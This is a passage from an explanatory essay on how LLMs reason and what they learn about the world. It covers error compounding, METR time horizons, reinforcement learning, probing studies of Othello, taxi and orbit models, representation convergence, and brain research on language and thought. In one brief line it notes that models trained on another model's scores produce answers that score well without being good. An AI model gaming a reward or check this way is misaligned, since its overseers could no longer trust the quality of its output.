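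The algebra is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that every token carries the same risk and that no error can be undone. Most of the risk is in a few decisions. Other tokens carry hardly any, because the rest of a word or a routine line of algebra is easy to predict, and many wordings would do equally well. Errors are not independent either, since a model may get nearly every step right if it has understood the question and every step wrong if it hasn't.

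LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, but once off course has a 10% chance per step of getting back. The probability of being on course then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), about 91%, instead of falling towards zero as the answer gets longer. R1-Zero makes this kind of correction when it writes "wait" and reworks its earlier steps. Its accuracy rose as its answers got longer, the opposite of what one would expect from LeCun's argument. Tools also help, because an agent can learn from a failed test that something in its program is wrong.

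But the model must still be able to repair its errors. If it catches 90% of them immediately and never finds the rest, the argument still holds with e at 0.1%, and the decline is only slower. An agent that has deleted the wrong files may be unable to recover them.

Measurements of long tasks are therefore more useful than the formula. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. The table gives values that METR published in January 2026. The last column converts them into a failure rate, assuming that failure is equally likely in every minute of work.

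| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Implied failure rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 0.2% |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% but hardly affects the comparison. LeCun is right that models fail more often on longer tasks. But the rate of failure fell by a factor of about 90 in under three years while models still wrote token by token, so it is not a fixed property of writing that way.

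METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore can't show whether the best models now manage tasks of 20 hours or 60, or whether errors begin to pile up again on longer tasks. The time horizon is also based on a 50% success rate, which is far below what most employers would accept, and tasks that software can score are tidier than most work.

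Time horizons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning either, since newer models also differ from older ones in many other ways. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Developers could multiply spending on reinforcement learning many times over while it was small, but they cannot keep doing so for long.

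Another forum post gives some idea of what written reasoning contributes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 without a chain of thought, so it had to answer immediately. Its 50% time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the uncertainty is wide and the tasks differed from METR's. That is surprisingly long without written reasoning, and the post's forecasters had not expected a horizon of 30 minutes before the end of the decade. It is still far shorter than the many hours that leading models reach when they can write, use tools and check their work.

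### Debates in a chain of thought

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models do well because they stage something like a debate, not just because their chains of thought are long. They collected answers to 8,262 problems from two models trained to reason, one of which was DeepSeek-R1 (the finished successor to R1-Zero), and from ordinary models without that training. They then used another LLM to count four behaviours in the text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other and reconciling them. On the same problems, after adjusting for length, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective.

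An LLM asked to look for perspectives may find them too readily. Kim and colleagues found that its counts agreed substantially with a human rater's. They also gave it transcripts of real debates without the speakers' names, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. This shows that it can tell real speakers apart, but not that a chain of thought contains several reasoners, since one person thinking on paper also writes "no, that can't be right". Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a chain of thought contains several reasoners.

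They also tried to change the behaviour directly. Using a method that splits a network's internal activity into thousands of separate patterns, they found one that is active on words such as "Oh!" in conversation. They then strengthened it in a small model solving arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviours became more common. Weakening the pattern made them less common but lowered accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%. The model's normal performance therefore seems to have depended little on these behaviours, even though increasing them helped. Strengthening the pattern also made checking and backtracking more frequent, which may account for part of the gain.

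In a third experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning began to include self-questioning and contrasts between approaches, though neither was rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems, reaching 38% accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28%. These results come from small models and simple tasks, so they are weak support for the social theory of intelligence that some of the same researchers base on them, which a later section discusses. They better support the narrower finding that reinforcement learning can favour a way of reasoning that isn't directly rewarded, if it leads to more correct answers.

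### Is it still a model of human text?

A pretrained model's probabilities estimate what a writer would put next. After reinforcement learning they no longer do, because the training has raised the probability of whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, which few writers do. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. The training penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move a long way from human text.

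Yet nearly all the information in such a model comes from text. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so the 5.3 million verdicts in DeepSeek's run provided less than a megabyte of information, while pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's final output but did not reshape the internal patterns associated with arithmetic errors.

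Those few bits record whether the model's own attempts worked, and no amount of reading supplies that information. A system trained this way is therefore no longer only a model of human text, although human text supplied most of its knowledge. Silver and Sutton propose that systems learn mainly from such experience.

This kind of training also needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because training on another model's scores tends to produce answers that score well without being good. It had no reliable check for writing, so it relied on examples from people and a short period of reinforcement learning. On tasks without a good check, a model depends much more on what it has already learned from text.

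## What a network learns about the world from text

An LLM gets most of its knowledge from human text. It might store statistics about which words tend to follow which, or it might instead form a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, and use that to make its predictions. Both would give the same answers to many ordinary questions, but word statistics help little with a situation nobody has written about.

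### Why prediction might require a world model

One argument starts from compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a text file, using about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. Pretraining lowers the average of −log p, so it also shortens the compressed file. The best way to make a file very short is to find the rule that produced it. A list of all the sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 lines, but a program that adds needs only a few lines and also works for four-digit numbers.

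Word statistics also cover only short sequences. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 possible sequences of four tokens, several million times the number of tokens in DeepSeek's pretraining text. Most of those sequences are nonsense, but any passage of reasonable length soon differs from everything written before it, and a table of which token followed each earlier sequence then has no matching entry.

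What does carry over to new passages is the situation that the words describe. Suppose a story says that Mina put her keys in a drawer, moved them to her coat and then lent the coat to her brother. A network that keeps track of the keys can predict whom she phones when she gets home. The position of the keys is a hidden cause of the next word, even though the text doesn't mention it at that point. (People have also sorted the world into words and concepts before they write, which may do some of the network's work for it. A later section takes up that claim.)

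People often make the stronger claim that good prediction forces a network to model the world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, such as board games. If a model is always right about which tokens may come next, it allows exactly the sequences that the rules allow, and in that sense it has recovered the world.

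Near-perfect prediction guarantees much less about what a network has learned than perfect prediction does. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The argument from prediction therefore shows that a world model would be useful to a network, but whether training produces one has to be tested by experiment.

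### How to test for one

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions from the philosophical literature. The network's internal structure must match the structure of the world, and the network must use that match.

Researchers test the first condition with probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact, such as whether a square on a board is occupied, from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). A probe can succeed by computing the fact itself from information about the input, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

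Testing the second condition requires an intervention. Researchers alter the network's activations until the probe detects a different fact, then check whether the network's predictions change to match. If they don't, the network may represent the fact without using it.

### The Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over any opposing discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, in order. Its input did not include the board, the rules or the current colour of any disc, which may have flipped several times.

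Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible openings, trained another copy without any games that began with it, and tested that copy on ordinary games. Its error rate was 0.02%, so it could not have relied on remembering whole games.

A two-layer probe could read whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues also altered the network's activations to change one square, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 if they hadn't changed. The intervention worked equally well on another 1,000 boards that can't arise in legal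 play. This is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from a representation of the board.

Simpler, linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. But *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation in the same network by describing each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher was looking for the wrong description. The finding isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

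It is less clear how useful the board representation is for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks on Othello and then gave them small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that relies on a representation of the board should give the same answer for two games that have reached the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71, so training on Othello had not helped.

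Vafa and colleagues suspect that the networks keep "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves and neglect the rest. When they trained networks to write out the whole board, the resulting boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the same moves as the real position. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a probe error of 1.7% per square comes to about one wrong square per board, and the interventions tested only the prediction of legal moves, the task the network had been trained on.

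### Inside real LLMs

An LLM's training text covers far more than a single board game, so researchers test for parts of the world whose structure they know. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that linear probes could recover the rough location of places, and the dates of people and events, from Llama 2's activations as it processed their names. A year earlier, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used prompts instead of probes and found that larger LLMs could match direction words to positions in a simple grid world, and could do the same on grids with other layouts. These results suggest that text carries a good deal of spatial structure. However, recovering a city's coordinates with a probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses them.

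Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, came closer to showing that a model uses the information it represents. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activations changes the probability that the model will produce each token, now or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts makes it possible to list the words that the activations make the model more likely to say at some point, even if it is about to say something else.

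When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, the lens showed a bug in code the model was reading and the function of a protein given only as a sequence. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently and made simple inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning.

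The paper compares this arrangement to the global workspace theory of the brain and takes no position on subjective experience. The lens finds only concepts named by a single token, and most of its readings from the first third of the layers cannot be interpreted. Anthropic was also studying its own model. The results are good evidence that an LLM forms assessments of what it reads and reasons with them. They do not show whether those assessments are as consistent with each other as the squares of an Othello board.

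### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used taxi routes to test consistency in their 2024 study. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which their data represent as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example contained an origin, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "NW". One set of routes followed the shortest path, another the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths, and a third was random.

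The networks did very well on standard measures. Nearly 100% of their preferred turns were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers then tried two harder tests. The first used pairs of routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination, so the same continuations should be possible from both. A compression score of 1 means the network always treats the two routes alike. In the second test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might require.

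The table gives the results, with a later probe result from Beckmann and colleagues in the last column.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Intersections a probe reliably identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 12.7% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 99.6% |

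Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added errors to genuine routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

Beckmann and colleagues looked inside the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion. They found that it contained a faithful map and used it. When they altered the activations to move the taxi to a different corner, the probability of the correct move from the new corner rose from 10% to 57% on average. The network also represented the direction of the destination. Without this representation, the moves stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant goals.

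The network sometimes lost track of the current position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, so the signals for different intersections interfere. The test routes made this worse because their ends were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised success under heavy detours from 63% to 72%, which supports this explanation, but more than a quarter of the rides still failed.

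The reply rescues only one of the three networks. In those trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify fewer than a fifth of the intersections. (Vafa and colleagues' own probe had found the current intersection in over 90% of examples even there. The two teams used different probes, and one counted examples while the other counted intersections, so a single probe score deserves some caution.)

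The kind of training data seems to have mattered most. Random walks show a network more ways of reaching the same corner than shortest paths do. The random-walk set was also the largest, at 4.7 billion tokens, but the noisy shortest paths, with 1.7 billion, did no better than the plain ones, with 120 million. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games coped with forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately. It isn't obvious which kind of data human text resembles. People write with a purpose, like drivers taking the shortest route, but the web also contains a wide variety of purposes, mistakes and invented situations.

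Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) repeated the taxi task in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* and found that adding layers to the network improved results substantially, but widening it hardly helped.

### Orbits without Newton

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues examined whether a network can go from predicting accurately to finding the underlying law, as astronomy did between Kepler and Newton. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, which Newton later explained with a force that also accounts for much else.

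The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system. Its force predictions for the rest were poor.

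They repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. Each of the five samples gave a different, nonsensical formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

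That comparison is somewhat generous. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit if the star is far heavier, so even a good physicist could not work out the force on an unfamiliar planet from its path alone. The simulation also left out the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict the orbits, and the network had little reason to represent forces. This makes the failure less surprising, though it doesn't excuse the poor results for our own solar system, where the network had some true forces to learn from. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study, describes the reason for the failure as still unclear.

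The experiment is evidence against the hope that a network will learn the underlying law just by learning to predict accurately. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, but Lemos and colleagues, who developed it, had built Newton's laws of motion into its design.

### Do text and vision networks converge?

If networks learn the structure of the world, networks trained on different kinds of data should come to represent it in similar ways. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's image of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things. They observed that as vision and language models get larger, they represent things in more similar ways, and suggested that both are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

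Researchers usually measure how similarly a vision network and a language model represent the world by comparing neighbours. They take about 1,000 pictures with matching texts. For each pair, they list the 10 most similar pictures according to the vision network and the 10 most similar texts according to the language model, and count how many pairs appear on both lists. Chance gives an overlap of about 1%. The language model Qwen2.5-72B scores 15.4% against the vision network DINOv2 (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*). That is far above chance, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. The version with 3 billion parameters scores 12.5%, so the model 24 times larger is only slightly closer to the vision network.

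Balestriero and LeCun say they have turned the hypothesis into a theorem about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), LeCun's favoured design for world-model systems. In a JEPA, a network learns to give similar representations to two views of the same thing. The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of situations, that each picture or text identifies exactly one, and that training pairs up the same situations in both media. Training the picture network and training the text network are then the same mathematical problem in different notation. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, both networks arrive at it.

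The theorem does not cover LLMs. Next-token prediction in effect pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, and the two share an author's wording and style as well as a subject. Balestriero and LeCun therefore expect an LLM to use part of its capacity for wording, which has no counterpart in pictures. They have not proved this and offer it as a prediction to test.

Their tests support it. A text JEPA that learned from different descriptions of the same image needed 21.6 million samples to reach the alignment that next-token prediction reached with 900 million. With 900 million samples, a JEPA of only 109 million parameters scored 18.4%, more than Qwen2.5-72B. Both researchers list AMI Labs, LeCun's company, as an affiliation, so they have an interest in the result. Alignment with a vision network is also a narrow measure. The small JEPA scores higher on it than a model 660 times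 its size, but that doesn't show it can do other things the larger model does, such as write a program.

Critics question how much the neighbour measure can establish. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for inflation caused by large models and by comparing many layers. Agreement on neighbours still grew after the correction, but most of the growth in measures of overall similarity disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed that growth, so overall convergence remains an open question. They agree that neighbour overlap is a weak criterion for such a large claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what kind of sameness they mean. Almost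 any two networks will match if the standard is loose enough and the sample is limited.

### Do these results carry over to frontier systems?

The experiments support a view between the two described at the start of this section. Networks can form and use real models of what produces their data, but these models are partial, and the training task affects what they include. For example, the random-walk taxi network has similar representations for intersections that allow the same turns, much as the Othello networks seem to group boards by their legal moves.

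Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained on only one kind of sequence. The taxi networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the orbit network was not trained on any text about gravity. A frontier LLM has been trained on physics textbooks, can state Newton's law and can write a program that applies it, so its failure to infer the law from coordinates alone would matter much less in practice.

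Small worlds, such as a board game or a city's streets, are easier to learn in one respect, because they have a fixed set of states and exact rules. The world that people write about has neither, and text describes it incompletely. Researchers also can't check what an LLM has learned about it against a known board or street map, so the most important case is also the hardest one to test strictly.

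Vafa and colleagues ran one such test on LLMs in 2024, using puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21 out of 1. GPT-4 had no training in long reasoning, and today's models might do far better. The result is still a reason not to infer a coherent world model from correct answers alone, even in an LLM.

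## Language and thought in the human brain

Neuroscientists can now test whether language and thought are the same thing, and most of their evidence suggests they are not. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute, told WBUR's *Brainwaves* (2026) that many people once believed they were, and that early AI researchers modelled thinking as logical deduction. The question matters for LLMs because if people thought in language, a machine that mastered language would also have mastered much of thought. Some critics of LLMs have concluded that a system trained on language will never think, but this does not follow from the evidence.

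### The language network

In the Nature review *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue that no form of thinking tested so far requires language. They dispute several claims about the role of language in thought. The strongest is that all thought needs words and grammar. Weaker versions hold that only some kinds of thought do, that language merely makes thinking easier, or that children need language to develop certain abilities but adults no longer need it for them.

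Testing any of these requires knowing which parts of the brain process language. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The exact position of the language areas varies from person to person, so researchers begin with a localizer, a short task that finds them in each participant. The participant reads sentences and then a similar-looking but meaningless control, such as lists of made-up words like "blunker". The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network, which lies mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere.

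The brain's language network responds more strongly to lists of unconnected words than to lists of nonsense words, but less strongly than to sentences. This suggests that it handles both the meanings of words and the way they combine. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and is active both when people understand language and when they produce it. It therefore seems to hold knowledge of the language itself, separate from the skills of hearing and articulation.

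The researchers then give the same person other tasks and measure the same areas. The language network barely responds during arithmetic, formal logic, working-memory tasks, reading computer code and working out what someone else believes. The multiple demand network instead responds to difficult problems of many kinds, including mathematics and code, and the theory of mind network responds when people think about other people's thoughts. Parts of these networks are right next to the language areas, so averaging over many brains without a localizer could easily blur them together.

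Judging pictures of events is at least one partial exception. In 2021, Anna Ivanova and colleagues found that this task engages the language network, though less than judging sentences about the same events does. Yet two people with severe damage to that network could judge the pictures about as well as healthy people. So an area can be active during a task that does not need it, perhaps because people silently describe what they see. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some neuroscientists think this field relies too heavily on fMRI. Researchers need to study people who have lost their language to show whether thinking requires it.

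### Thinking after losing language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. In its severest form, people can neither produce nor understand more than a few words. Fedorenko and colleagues cite a series of studies in which such people could still reason:

- Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men who had severe difficulties with grammar. All three could do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, in which the order of operations matters much as word order does in a sentence.
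- Nicolai Klessinger and colleagues (2007) described one man with severe aphasia who could do algebra.
- Ian Apperly and colleagues (2006) tested one patient on false beliefs, including what one person wrongly thinks another person believes. He did as well as people without brain damage.

These samples are tiny, but a single clear case of someone doing algebra without language is enough to show that algebra does not require it. A few cases can't show how often reasoning survives, since researchers are more likely to write up a striking patient than a typical one. The patients had also used language for decades before their injuries, so their cases provide little evidence about whether they could have learned algebra without it.

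The reverse pattern also occurs. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language, according to Fedorenko and colleagues. Some people with brain damage reason poorly but still speak and understand language normally. Language is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kinds of thought tested so far.

### Signs that language is for communication

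Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the structure of languages suits communication. A good code for communication should be easy to produce and understand, and sentences are harder to process when words that depend on each other are further apart. In "Lana ate five apples", for example, "five" is linked to "apples" but has no direct link to "Lana". In their example "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between linked words add up to 13. The same sentence in Japanese word order gives 15. Two other orders, which combine features of English and Japanese in ways that few languages do, give 20 and 22. Across 37 languages, linked words are closer together than they would be in random order.

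The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that ambiguity counts against this view, because an ambiguous signal seems badly designed for communication. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is useful when listeners can rely on context, since speakers can then reuse short words. Ambiguity would be odder in a medium for thought, because our thoughts do not seem ambiguous to us.

This is good evidence that communication has shaped languages. It is weaker evidence that language does nothing for thought, because something shaped for one purpose can also help with another. In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull argues from aesthetic philosophy and linguistic theory that language isn't "for" anything and creates thoughts instead of expressing them. The patient studies are a serious problem for that position, at least if it means that people need language to form each new thought.

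### Evidence that language helps

The best evidence on the other side concerns weaker claims. In 2015, Juliana Baldo and colleagues reported that people with aphasia did badly on reasoning tests that contain no words, and that those with the worst language problems did worst. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) cites this result against Fedorenko and colleagues, along with an older finding that people with aphasia have difficulty seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Seeing this requires attending to one feature and ignoring the rest, which is a large part of abstract reasoning.

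However, a stroke usually damages more than one network. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that it may therefore impair language and reasoning together only because the areas involved are neighbours. Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in 80 people with brain damage by estimating how much of each person's damage fell within each network. Damage to the multiple demand network predicted lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but damage to the language network did not. This is more informative than Baldo's correlation because it separates the two explanations, though a small contribution from language could go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

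Studies of adults with aphasia don't show what role language plays in childhood. Many deaf children have hearing parents who don't sign, so they may spend years with almost no language. Lupyan and colleagues report that these children struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Baldo's study also described a woman, deaf from birth, who first received hearing aids and language teaching at 32. She did well on several spatial tests but poorly on reasoning with abstract patterns. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language deprivation does harm and delays some kinds of reasoning, but they stress that people who grow up this way can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and work out chains of causes.

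The two groups agree about much of this. Lupyan and colleagues note that adults with aphasia have no marked difficulty reasoning about other people's beliefs, and they suggest that language matters mainly while a child is learning about minds. After all, we usually find out what people think because they tell us. Fedorenko and colleagues also describe language as a critical source of information about the world. The groups still disagree about whether words only provide information or also change how a child can think. Deprivation studies can hardly separate these two effects, because a child without language misses both, and often misses much ordinary conversation and schooling too.

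Experiments that teach particular words give better evidence on this point, because the experimenter decides who learns them. The psychologist Dedre Gentner has argued that relational words help children reason about relations. In one kind of experiment, calling a big object "daddy" and a small one "baby" draws children's attention to relative size, and they then succeed at tasks they would otherwise fail. Teaching non-human primates a symbol for "same" can have a similar effect. These results support the idea that labels can help a learner notice a relation, but they don't show that labels are necessary for noticing it.

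Researchers can also interfere with language in healthy adults, usually by having them repeat words or numbers during another task to keep their inner speech busy. Lupyan found in 2009 that this made it harder to sort things by a single feature, such as colour, much as aphasia seems to. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that such effects need not come from the language network. Repeating numbers also occupies short-term memory and the areas that plan speech, and a 2023 study by Yael Benn and colleagues found that sorting objects into categories does not engage the language network. Inner speech probably helps with some tasks, at least by keeping a rule or a goal in mind, but doing a task less well without it does not mean being unable to do it.

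### Separate in adults, but how did they develop?

Lupyan and colleagues' most important objection is that separate brain areas in adults show how the brain does a task now, but not how it learned to do it. This objection would hold even if every imaging result were right. They argue that grammar and the sounds of speech require specialised processing, which becomes separate from the rest of cognition as a person becomes expert. A woman who learned arithmetic from lessons in English may later add numbers with little activity in her language network, even though those lessons taught her how.

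Fedorenko and colleagues answer that language and reasoning are already separate in the brains of young children. The evidence they cite goes back only to about age four, when a child has already been listening and talking for years. They list the period from six months to three years among their open questions, because toddlers are hard to scan with fMRI. One would expect language to have its greatest effect on how a child learns to think during that period, so the scans do not yet refute Lupyan and colleagues.

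Babies, apes and crows solve problems without language, which Fedorenko and colleagues count as further evidence on their side. Lupyan and colleagues can accept this. They agree that experience without language is enough for the intelligence of other animals, and claim a special role for language only in more distinctively human abilities such as analogy and a sophisticated understanding of other minds. (They also have a positive case, which begins with number words and belongs to the next section.)

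The evidence so far suggests that adults can do many kinds of thinking without their language network, but that language probably helps people acquire some of those abilities. Nobody yet knows how much of that help comes from the information language carries.

### Riley's argument

Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, a venture that aims to improve public understanding of human cognition and generative AI, brought this research into the dispute about LLMs in November 2025. His essay in The Verge, *Large Language Mistake*, relies mainly on Fedorenko and colleagues. Its main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

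1. Human thinking is largely independent of language.
2. LLMs are models of language.
3. Therefore, better LLMs will not think.

Riley states the conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others. He says we have "little reason to believe" that better models of language will match human intelligence, but also that LLMs only emulate the communicative function of language, however many data centres companies build. The stronger version spread more widely. The discussion site Slashdot headlined its summary *'AI Can't Think'*, and Futurism reported an expert's view that LLMs are "fundamentally incapable of being intelligent".

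The first premise is well supported for adults, but the second is ambiguous. An LLM models the knowledge of words and grammar that the language network holds, but it also models what people have written, and people write with the help of the rest of their brains. For example, someone who works out 412 + 379 uses the multiple demand network and then writes down 791. An LLM can use knowledge of addition to predict those digits, but grammar doesn't help.

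So Riley's argument conflates what people think with and what a machine can learn from. The brain studies concern only the first. A network trained only on lists of Othello moves still formed a representation of the board. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post replying to Riley, makes a similar point. Fedorenko and colleagues say that language "reflects" the sophistication of human cognition, and a reflection carries information about its source. Text could therefore contain traces of thought even though the brain processes language and thought in different places.

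One can also test the inference against what LLMs do. If the separation in the brain limited what a system could learn from text, LLMs should be worst at tasks that don't activate the language network, such as arithmetic, formal logic and computer code. But mathematics and programming are among the areas in which LLMs have improved most. Riley counts problem-solving as evidence that people with aphasia can think, which makes it harder for him to argue that LLMs solve such problems without really thinking.

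Riley's answer to whether AI could become intelligent by a different route from ours, as chess programs became good at chess, is "Maybe!" But he sees no obvious reason to expect this from training on text, because people know things that are hard to put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. This argument is about what text leaves out and doesn't depend on brain scans. He also claims that AI can't become dissatisfied with existing ideas and so will never replace them, which is a claim about discovery. Each claim needs its own evidence. In a follow-up that the blog post quotes, he says his point is that more linguistic data will not be enough for "omniscient robots", which few of his opponents would dispute.

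The research does remove one reason for expecting LLMs to become intelligent. If thought consisted of language, mastering language would guarantee thought, but it doesn't. The more relevant half of the evidence, which Riley hardly uses, is about people who speak well but reason poorly. It is a good reason not to treat fluent writing as proof of sound reasoning. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, makes a related objection to claims that AGI has arrived. Engineers design LLMs to produce the kind of language that people take as a sign of intelligence, so he considers it circular to use that language as the test. This objection is strong when the evidence is a convincing conversation, but much weaker when it is a program that runs correctly or a proof that software has checked.

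### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), including Fedorenko, used the same neuroscience to make a more careful prediction and did not reach Riley's conclusion. The paper notes that people convey much of their knowledge and reasoning through language, so a model can learn these from language even if they are not themselves linguistic.

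The paper distinguishes two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and uses "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. In people, the language network supports formal competence, and functional competence also needs other brain networks.

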